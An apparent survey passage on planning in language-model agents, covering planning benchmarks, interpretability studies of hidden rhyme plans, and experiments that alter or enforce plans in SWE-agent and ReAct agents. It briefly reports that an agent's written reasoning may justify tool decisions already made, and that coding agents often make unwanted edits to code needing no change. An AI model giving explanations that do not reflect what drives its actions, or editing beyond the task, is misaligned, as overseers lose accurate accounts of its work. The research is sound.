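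Claude Code wrote working programs for two behaviors, greeting visitors and guarding a location, but it tended to put the decisions into ordinary step-by-step Python code, a tendency Berenz and colleagues attribute to its training data. Without guidelines, the two programs had 40 pieces of decision logic in the reactive script and 41 in Python. With guidelines written by an expert, they had 76 in the script and 19 in Python. The comparison is small and measures how the programs were organized, not how well the robot performed.

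In this arrangement, the language model writes the robot's program, as Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's. The program is reactive and contains no fixed sequence of steps, so a language model's text can control action completely without being a classical plan.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, put a classical planner in charge of language-model agents. In their demonstration, the planner decides what a traveler has to book and in what order. A language-model agent then searches for flights or hotels and chooses one, using details the planner lacks, such as the budget. After each booking attempt, a monitor checks for conflicts with the plan. It repeats a booking that failed, but if a booking succeeded and contradicts the plan, it updates the planner's description of the world and requests a new plan.

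This system closely resembles Shakey's, except that the agent has some freedom in how it carries out each step. The plan works both as a program for the order of the bookings and as a resource for choosing a hotel.

### Writing a complete plan on request

One objection to treating language-model agents as improvisers is that recent models can plan like a classical planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this on 360 new problems from eight domains of a planning competition. Without using tools, each model had to write a full plan from a formal description of the actions, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program checked the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. A second version of the test replaced all the meaningful names with random strings. The table shows how many problems each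 system solved.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, but results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 in another, where LAMA solved 34. The models also used far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds. The older claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems like these, and newer models have come out since.

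Smaller models show a more specific weakness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some asked whether an action was possible or what it would change, and others whether the agent could ever reach a certain situation. Huang and colleagues found that two abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

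P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each a question demands, and σ converts each difference, θᵢ − bᵢ, into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20 give 0.19, and raising the first to 0.99 increases the result only to 0.198.

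Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which concerns the next action and its immediate effects, but did little for the second, which concerns what is reachable. An agent that acts one step at a time and looks at the result relies mostly on the first ability, but it needs the second to recognize that it has reached a dead end or is about to. The leading models that Corrêa and colleagues tested may have overcome this weakness, but Huang and colleagues did not test them.

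None of this shows that plans control what the models do as agents. In the planning tests, nobody acted on the plans the models produced. A model could write an excellent plan and then ignore it, as a person who can list all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi may still solve the puzzle by looking at the disks.

The tests also supplied a complete and correct list of possible actions and their effects, which a coding agent usually lacks. In the invented bug fix, even a flawless planner would have produced the same useless third step if it had been told that the page count was wrong.

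Corrêa and colleagues report that in problems with stacks of blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and requires almost no search. A model can therefore write a very long plan by following a simple routine in an imagined world, much as Blockhead did in a simulated one.

The planning results are more directly relevant to the claim about design. When a model can write valid plans for a well-described task, enforcing those plans is more reasonable than it was with GPT-4.1.

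### Plans that are not written down

Another objection is that a model might have a plan in its hidden states that it never writes down. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

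Researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" in a language model at the line break in a rhyming poem, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern made the model end the line with "habit" more often and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found such planned words in only about half the poems they studied, though their method may have missed some.

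Changing the pattern changed the words, which is good evidence of a hidden plan. Later researchers divide the effect into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in hidden states between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the hidden state at the end of a first line. The second line then tended to take the new rhyme, and its earlier words changed too. They concluded that hidden planning is universal, even in the smallest of these models.

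Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made that choice less likely, so it was planning one word ahead. In couplets, the larger models often carried information about the rhyme forward, but there was little sign that they chose the earlier words to prepare for it.

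The disagreement comes partly from where the information is stored. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the largest models' hidden states at the line break, about eight tokens before it appeared. When they replaced those states with states from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models changed theirs when they replaced the state at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues had used whichever of the two places worked better, so a model could count as planning in their test without storing a plan at the line break.

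Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models instead retrieve the sound they have to match from the end of the first line when they are near the end of the second. This is rather like what Brooks's robots did, except that the models' "world" is the text on the page.

In step-by-step reasoning, the planning horizon can be even shorter. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while it is still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times. The probe's accuracy was no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the probe could sometimes predict a rough answer near the start.

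The closest evidence of an agent's plan comes from a maze study by Arghal and colleagues. They used probes to recover sequences of several upcoming moves from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Longer sequences were easier to recover before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when the states mostly contained information about the next move.

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), an agent's hidden states reliably indicated whether it needed a tool, even when the agent failed to act accordingly. The maze results therefore don't establish that a hidden sequence of moves controlled the agent.

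These findings make it risky to infer that a model has no plan because it hasn't written one down. But the best causal evidence is for plans covering a line of verse or less, and a single command from a coding agent can be longer than that. None of these studies showed a hidden plan controlling a series of actions with new observations in between, as in a bug fix.

Hidden planning over short distances could still affect how one reads an agent's explanations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applies this kind of detection to reasoning models and finds decisions to use a tool before they appear in the text. The reasoning that an agent writes before calling a tool may therefore be partly a justification of a decision it has already made.

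## Experiments that change the plan an agent is given

Researchers can change the plan in an agent's prompt and run the agent again, which they can't easily do with a plan in a model's hidden states. This lets them apply two of the four tests, removing the plan and altering it, on a large scale. Liu and colleagues did so in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model.

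The experiments tested eight plan settings on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software problems reported on GitHub, and on 31 tasks from a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. The total number of runs matches ten per model on each task, one for each setting plus two repeats of the standard plan.

### Four phases and a score

The four phases of SWE-agent's standard plan are *navigation*, *reproduction* of the bug, the *patch* and *validation*. Only tests that the agent writes itself count toward reproduction and validation, so running the project's existing tests is not part of the plan.

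Liu and colleagues label the actions in a run by phase and calculate three fractions, whose geometric mean is the compliance score:

coverage = planned phases that appear / phases in the plan

order = most planned phases whose first appearances are in the right order / phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan / (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase that appear)

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

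In one run, the agent spent three steps navigating, patched the code at the fourth and submitted the result. It carried out two of the plan's four phases, so coverage is 2/4. Those two are in the right order, but order is also scored out of four, so it is 2/4 as well. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, although the patch did not fix the bug.

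In another run, the agent did reproduction before navigation. It covered all four phases, three of them in the right order, and scored (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one because it reduces both coverage and order. The score also doesn't depend on how often an action is repeated, so running the project's existing tests once lowers fidelity as much as running them fifty times.

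Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the software. But the sample contained only the first action of each planned phase, so the researchers did not check the labels for actions outside the plan. A larger problem is that an agent can score high without using the plan. An agent that always worked through these four phases would score 1 even if it never read the prompt.

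With the standard plan, Devstral-small consistently followed the phases in order but added its own activities. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with an average fidelity of 0.99, but often omitted or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

Compliance was generally higher in runs that solved the task. This is weak evidence that following the plan helps, because an agent that gets stuck early will miss the later phases for that reason alone.

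### Removing the plan

In the no-plan setting, Liu and colleagues left only an instruction to change the code to meet the requirements in the issue description. Devstral-small still began by navigating, and most of its runs followed the standard sequence. GPT-5 mini also followed the standard phases but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly went from navigation straight to patching.

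The order in Devstral-small's runs therefore can't have depended on the plan in its prompt, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to training. Someone who saw only the runs with the standard plan could easily have credited the plan with order that the model would have produced anyway.

All four models still solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but substantial for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though it had followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can improve an agent's reasoning at each step even if the agent does not carry out the plan's phases. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' runs became simpler, and the models often settled on a patch too early.

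This is roughly what one would expect if the plan were a resource, but DeepSeek-R1 is not a reliable example. In several of the other altered settings, it often wrote its tool calls as plain text, and the scaffold ended the run after repeated errors. This happened in 349 runs when the plan omitted reproduction and in 413 when it included an extra summary. If removing the whole plan caused some of the same errors, part of DeepSeek-R1's drop in performance had little to do with planning. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence because its performance also fell substantially, and Liu and colleagues report no such errors for it.

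Removing the plan sometimes helped. Without it, GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan, Devstral-small solved 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Many of these gains were due to chance. When Liu and colleagues excluded tasks whose results varied between repeated runs with the standard plan, the gains fell to 4 tasks for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

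In these cases, the agent with the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly patched the code but failed to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, so the plan clearly made these runs worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have seen the correct patch in training and that the instruction to reproduce the bug led it away from what it remembered.

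### Plans with a phase missing, added or moved

Four settings removed or added a phase. The table gives average compliance with the *altered* plan, first for solved tasks and then for unsolved ones.

| Model | Reproduction removed | Validation removed | Existing tests added | Summary added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
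| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced many bugs, but less consistently than with no plan. Both also solved notably fewer tasks. The drop in reproduction is probably the study's best evidence that the two models used the plan, because their training was the same in both settings and the difference must come from the prompt. People who followed Agre's directions to the subway crossed a street that the directions left out, but these agents supplied the missing step less reliably.

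Removing the validation phase from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly, because it relied on that phase to detect wrong patches. Performance fell only slightly for DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan. Devstral-small's performance fell less than it had when the reproduction phase was removed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's formatting errors make this effect look larger than it is, and DeepSeek-V3's small loss shows that the effect depends on which phase is missing. The results for the other two models still make sense, because without a plan they can fall back on a trained routine that includes the phase, while a plan that omits it gives them some reason to skip it.

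One of the extended plans told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the start and again after validation. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests without being told to, and their success rates barely changed. Devstral-small's fidelity in solved runs was 1.00, compared with 0.53 when the plan left out reproduction, largely because the plan now listed both reproduction and running the existing tests. Rewriting the plan to match the agent's habits can therefore raise its compliance score. Devstral-small also ran the existing tests after navigating, although the plan put them first.

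DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks with this plan. Liu and colleagues think the long test output drew the model away from the bug and toward problems with the test environment. The other extended plan included a step for summarizing the changes before submission, which had little effect except on DeepSeek-R1.

They conclude that an added phase helps only if it fits the model's existing strategy. A plan drawn from the agent's own experience should fit better, and *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) tests such plans. The agent attempts a task, condenses the attempt into a short plan, and uses the plan when it tries again. With GPT-5, its success rate was 7.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of a simple coding agent. But the plan also contains information about the particular bug, so the gain may not come from a better fit with the model's strategy.

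In the next setting, the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this order and solved 196 tasks instead of 191. On the tasks with stable results, its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%, so the new order made almost no difference. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. Both it and GPT-5 mini solved moderately fewer tasks.

Liu and colleagues interpret Devstral-small's behavior as a preference for an effective workflow over the prescribed order. That may be right, since a test written before the patch can confirm where the bug is. But a model that was only repeating what it learned in training would have done the same.

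In the last setting, the scaffold reinserted the standard plan into the context every five steps. All four models solved more tasks, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Liu and colleagues say the reminders stopped agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. The compliance score would not reflect much of that improvement, because opening any file counts as navigation, whether or not it is relevant.

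### How far the results generalize

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across all models and settings. The DeepSeek models in particular mostly alternated between navigation and patching, often without reaching validation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the tasks are harder and less likely to have been in the models' training data.

These results come from only 31 tasks. Liu and colleagues began with 266 and kept those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan. The models failed nearly all the others, so this selection was reasonable, but it favors the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

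*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) applies the same compliance score to agents that an advisor program corrects during a run. Some successful runs on SWE-bench Pro still departed from the standard plan, and the paper describes these departures as productive because the runs succeeded. That inference is weak, since an agent can succeed despite wasted work.

Chance is a more serious difficulty. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan three times, and GPT-5 mini got the same result every time on 401 of the 497 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. Devstral-small's results therefore varied on 189 tasks, or 38%, with no change to its plan.

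They then compared the other settings on the stable tasks alone, which removes much but not all of the variation. Suppose an agent solves a task 90% of the time whatever the plan. It has a 73% chance of solving the task in all three standard runs, in which case the task would count as stable, but it would still fail one run in ten with any other plan. The total number of runs suggests that each of the other plans was run only once per task, so small differences between settings mean little.

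The study also used only one scaffold, and its models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest that plan violations come from training, memorized solutions and the growing amount of text that competes with the plan in the context, but they describe this as speculation. The reminder setting provides some evidence for the last cause, but the experiment did not vary how the models were trained.

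### Is a trained routine a plan?

Devstral-small's routine is a plan under Vera and Simon's broad definition, but probably not under Suchman's narrower one. The more useful question is whether the routine changes with the circumstances.

GPT-5 mini's routine adapts to the bug to some extent, since it usually skipped reproducing bugs that were easy to fix. Devstral-small's routine looks more like a fixed habit. It went through the same phases whether or not the prompt contained a plan, and it still reproduced the bug early when told to move that step. This habit is closer to a program than to improvisation, although the agent still has to decide what to read and how to test each bug. Devstral-small's runs contained 86 distinct actions on average, compared with 14 for DeepSeek-R1.

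The order comes partly from the labeling rule and partly from the task, since an agent can hardly patch a file it has not found. Reproduction is the phase an agent can most easily skip or move, so it reveals more about the model's habits than the other phases do.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compares the test-writing habits of six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote almost no new tests yet performed about as well as top-ranking agents. Each model wrote tests about as often on tasks it failed as on those it solved. This suggests that some of these habits come more from a model's training than from what the task requires. The finding is consistent with the losses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a model that has learned to rely on tests may do worse without them even if another model doesn't need them.

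A better way to expose a habit is to give the agent a task where the habit is wrong. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* does this with 200 bug reports that require no change to the code, for example because somebody has already fixed the bug. Five recent models in four scaffolds made unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases. An agent that responded well to the situation would have found nothing to patch.

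Instructing the agents to reproduce the problem before patching reduced these mistakes, but it also tended to make them leave a partly fixed bug alone when the code still needed a patch. Their test probably covered the part that already worked, and they relied too much on its result.

A trained routine resembles Pengi's wiring, except that training produced it rather than Agre and Chapman. Nobody writes it for the particular task, and the agent does not invent it on the spot. "Improvisation" therefore poorly describes the order of phases in Devstral-small's runs, even though nothing enforced that order.

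### Whether written reasoning affects the next action

The experiments with SWE-agent changed a plan at the beginning of the context. Earlier work examined the thoughts that ReAct agents write between actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (spring 2024), by Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati, reports tests on household tasks in ALFWorld. A ReAct prompt for these tasks contains two worked examples, and the researchers altered only those.

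In one version, they moved all the thoughts in an example to the start, so the model was given something like a complete plan followed by actions. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. They also tried examples of a different kind of task, such as heating food when the agent had to clean something. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

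| Model | Original examples | Thoughts moved to start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came first. Placebo thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and seemed to help GPT-4. Every model nearly always failed when the examples showed another task. Verma and colleagues therefore attribute success to the examples' similarity to the task, not to the thoughts.

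The results for Claude 3 Opus fit this conclusion less well. With placebo thoughts, it solved 18 of 60 tasks, down from 34, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered for the strongest model in the test. The experiment also changed only the thoughts in the examples, not those an agent wrote during its own task. Verma and colleagues looked briefly at the agent's own thoughts and found that GPT-3.5 Instruct's next action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time.

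Later researchers changed the agent's own reasoning and found large effects. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) uses 400 ALFWorld choices between two actions. When the experimenters inserted a plausible but wrong rationale, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases, while a model trained to judge actions followed it in only 28.25%. Removing the rationale lowered the trained model's accuracy from 86.50% to 80.75%. The trained model could therefore usually choose well without writing anything, but a misleading rationale could still change its choice.

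*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the start of an agent's reasoning from one decision was put into the context of a different one. Across 396 of these mismatched pairs, the model gave the action that belonged with the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen only 0.13 to 0.17. The influence was weaker when the model already strongly preferred an action, which helps reconcile the result with evidence that models sometimes reach a decision before they write their reasons.

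*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) separates the text from the circumstances more cleanly. Its agents, built on two small Qwen models, had to move files that could be locked or unlocked. When the agents used their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file, and they moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs of histories for one model and 41 of 104 for the other. When the experimenters supplied reasoning written for an unlocked file, the agents moved the locked file in 43 and 41 pairs, about as often as they had moved the unlocked one.

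In one version, a message announced that the lock had changed. The experimenters kept the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning fixed and changed the history, and its decision about moving the file changed in at most two pairs. The model followed the reasoning even when the rest of its context showed that the reasoning was wrong, as a simple executor follows a mistaken step.

These three experiments concern text that the model reads immediately before it acts. Older reasoning appears to matter less. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that much of an agent's past reasoning is redundant, but deleting more of it did not always save more reading. In a test on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, randomly deleting 10% of past reasoning reduced the total text the agent read during its runs by 60.5%, while deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. The deletions were too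 small to account for these savings directly. They changed which tools the agent called and when it stopped, which in turn affected what it read next.

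## Experiments that test whether agents carry out their own plans

People wrote the plans that Liu and colleagues gave to SWE-agent, and an agent might follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan for each task and checked whether their actions followed it. They also tested plan enforcement.

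### Three conditions and four planning modes

In the first condition, the agent ran the ordinary ReAct loop without a plan. In the second, the model chose one of four planning modes, wrote a plan of that kind, and ran the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, a scaffold built for the chosen mode controlled the order of work. It called the model repeatedly as a "worker" to carry out one piece of the plan at a time. The modes were:

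- *Predefined*: the model writes a complete list of steps, and workers carry them out with no revision of the list.
- *Sequential*: a worker carries out one step, then the model looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps.
- *Hierarchical*: the model divides the task into subgoals and keeps dividing until most pieces are single actions, which workers carry out.
- *Search*: the model writes up to four competing plans, workers try each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

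Oota and colleagues tested three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek-V4 below), Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, 1,341 web tasks from Mind2Web and 204 from WebArena. To compare the modes fairly, they also ran every mode on every task, regardless of which mode the model had chosen.

### How often agents kept to a plan in their context

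A program compared each unenforced plan with the actions that followed. It ignored steps that called for no action and allowed extra actions. It counted a plan as kept only if it could match every remaining step in the planned order. In one run, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but then carried out the steps in order, so by this rule it kept its plan.

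The table shows the percentage of plans that agents kept. Each cell gives the lowest and highest figures among the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 53–92 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 62–73 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 33–48 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
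| WebArena | 42–68 | 66–85 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12% on SWE-bench. Their WebArena figures are also inconsistent. In the text, they report rates of 65.6 to 69.1% and attribute them to short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table lists rates of 42.2 to 67.9% and averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps. If the table is right, short plans can't explain the high rate, because WebArena's plans were about as long as those on the other benchmarks. Agents also kept to plans of four or five steps more often on WebArena than on any other benchmark.

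The decline with length is less informative than it looks. Because a single missing step breaks a plan, longer plans will fail more often even if the agent follows each step equally well. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would follow 51% of three-step plans in full, 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's figures on ALFWorld for the three shortest groups are close to these, at 53%, 37% and 21%.

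The rule also penalizes revisions that the planning mode permits. DeepSeek-V4 chose the sequential mode for at least 107 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in each set of runs, and the instructions for this mode allowed the number and order of later steps to change. If an agent revised its steps after a surprise, the program would count its plan as broken even though the agent was doing what it had declared.

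In one run, the agent departed from its plans in both a useful and a harmful way. It had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can, and it wrote one plan for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there, which is a sensible way to use two plans as a resource. It then spent 16 actions at the microwave and never took the tomato to the garbage can. A single judgment of whether the agent kept to its plan cannot distinguish these departures.

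Human raters also found the question difficult. Two people judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.35, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55 runs. The program's agreement with each rater was similarly weak, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The exact percentages in the table are therefore uncertain, but a plan in the context clearly did not work as a program. The plan may still have influenced the agents despite the low rates, since an agent could break this rule by skipping one step out of six.

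### What enforcement changed

The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the household and software benchmarks. The last four columns are the enforced modes.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in context | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
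| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |

DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld partly support each side of the dispute about design. Putting a plan in the context helped only slightly, and revising the plan after each step worked better than sticking to a fixed one, as Agre and Chapman would have expected. But the agent did much better when the scaffold imposed a hierarchy than when the scaffold left the agent free to react to each observation.

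The results are less consistent across all four benchmarks. A plan in the context raised the success rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six. The enforced hierarchy beat having no plan in ten combinations, with both exceptions on Mind2Web. Sequential replanning beat a predefined plan in only seven. It did better with all three models on ALFWorld, but the predefined plan was clearly better for Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 on SWE-bench.

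This difference may depend on how much the agent learns as it works. An agent in ALFWorld doesn't know where objects are until it looks, so a plan made at the start is partly a guess. The SWE-bench agents could read all the code, but the scaffold blocked them from running tests, which removed the main source of surprises. Oota and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so this explanation is untested.

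The gains from enforcement were also smaller on SWE-bench, at least for the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4, which rose from 38.4% with no plan to 44.2% with the hierarchy. The other two models improved by about 15 or 16 percentage points from much lower starting rates. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than all three and may have less to gain.

### How strict the enforcement was

The scaffolds enforced plans less strictly than a simple executor would. In the predefined, hierarchical and search modes, each ALFWorld and SWE-bench worker received instructions to treat its step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and to ignore it if it did not fit the task. The scaffold controlled which step came next, and the worker decided whether and how to follow it. This resembles a three-layer robot whose middle layer can overrule the planner on details.

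The scaffold's record therefore shows that it assigned the steps in order, but not whether the workers completed them. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's workers completed about 10 of the 13 steps in an average hierarchical plan. On SWE-bench, they completed only about 2 of nearly 14, or 16%. These figures come from one set of runs. The hierarchy was still DeepSeek-V4's best mode on SWE-bench.

Carrying out the whole plan cannot explain that success. The hierarchy may have helped because it gave each worker a narrow task, or because the repeated calls made the model look at the code again. Repeating the experiment with the same steps in a shuffled order, or with each worker told only to continue, would show how much the plan's content contributed.

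Gemma-4 solved 15.3% of ALFWorld tasks with a plan in its context and 51.5% when the scaffold handed out the steps of a predefined plan. The order of steps alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The scaffold may have corrected a more basic fault, such as the model stopping too early.

### Extra attempts and extra computation

Search had an advantage because it made about 3.3 attempts per task on average, while the other modes made one. Its judge could not see the benchmark's results, but it could still discard attempts that had plainly failed. To test the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times on each task and had the same judge choose among the attempts.

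On ALFWorld, repeating the same loop brought DeepSeek-V4 to 52.6% and Qwen3.6 to 66.4%, still well below search. Even when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, the figures were only 60.0% and 75.8%. Trying different plans therefore helped more than repeating the loop on ALFWorld, but not on SWE-bench, where the repeated loop reached 41.0% and 30.4%, slightly more than search.

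The same control helps interpret the hierarchy's results, because the hierarchy also used more computation than the plain loop. DeepSeek-V4 solved 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks in one hierarchical attempt, far more than in the best of three attempts without a plan, so extra attempts would not have closed the gap. Qwen3.6 solved 71.4%, less than in its best of three, so the hierarchical structure may have contributed little to its gain.

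Oota and colleagues also write that three attempts with the hierarchy raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld to 96.3%, above the 91.8% from search. But their detailed table lists 96.3% for two attempts with search, so the text may be wrong. Even if the text is right, the comparison favors the hierarchy, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, while search had to choose an attempt without knowing which had succeeded.

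### Good plans and successful runs

A judge model also scored the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agents did. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 both in the sequential mode and when they were only in the context, but it solved about 64% of tasks in one case and 48% in the other. Its search plans averaged only 2.53 but led to the highest success rate.

Within each condition, the correlation between a plan's score and success was never above 0.181, so the scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. The judge may have been poor at recognizing good plans, and most plans scored so high that the scores varied little, which would also weaken any correlation. Still, if predefined plans had strictly controlled the workers, bad plans should have failed more often. For DeepSeek-V4, the correlation with predefined plans was practically zero, which is consistent with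 workers being free to ignore bad steps.

Models were also poor at choosing a planning mode. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 scored 72.1% when it chose the mode itself and 91.8% when it always used search. Oota and colleagues then shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each mode. The real choices did not reliably beat the shuffled ones on any benchmark, so the models seem to have favored certain modes overall rather than matched the mode to the task. Letting DeepSeek-V4 reason before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score to 65.6%, and adding eight worked examples then raised it to 81.2%.

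### How often to replan

The sequential mode reconsiders the plan after every step, which is not the only alternative to a fixed plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied the frequency directly. In their account, an agent should write a new plan when

expected gain from the new plan > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

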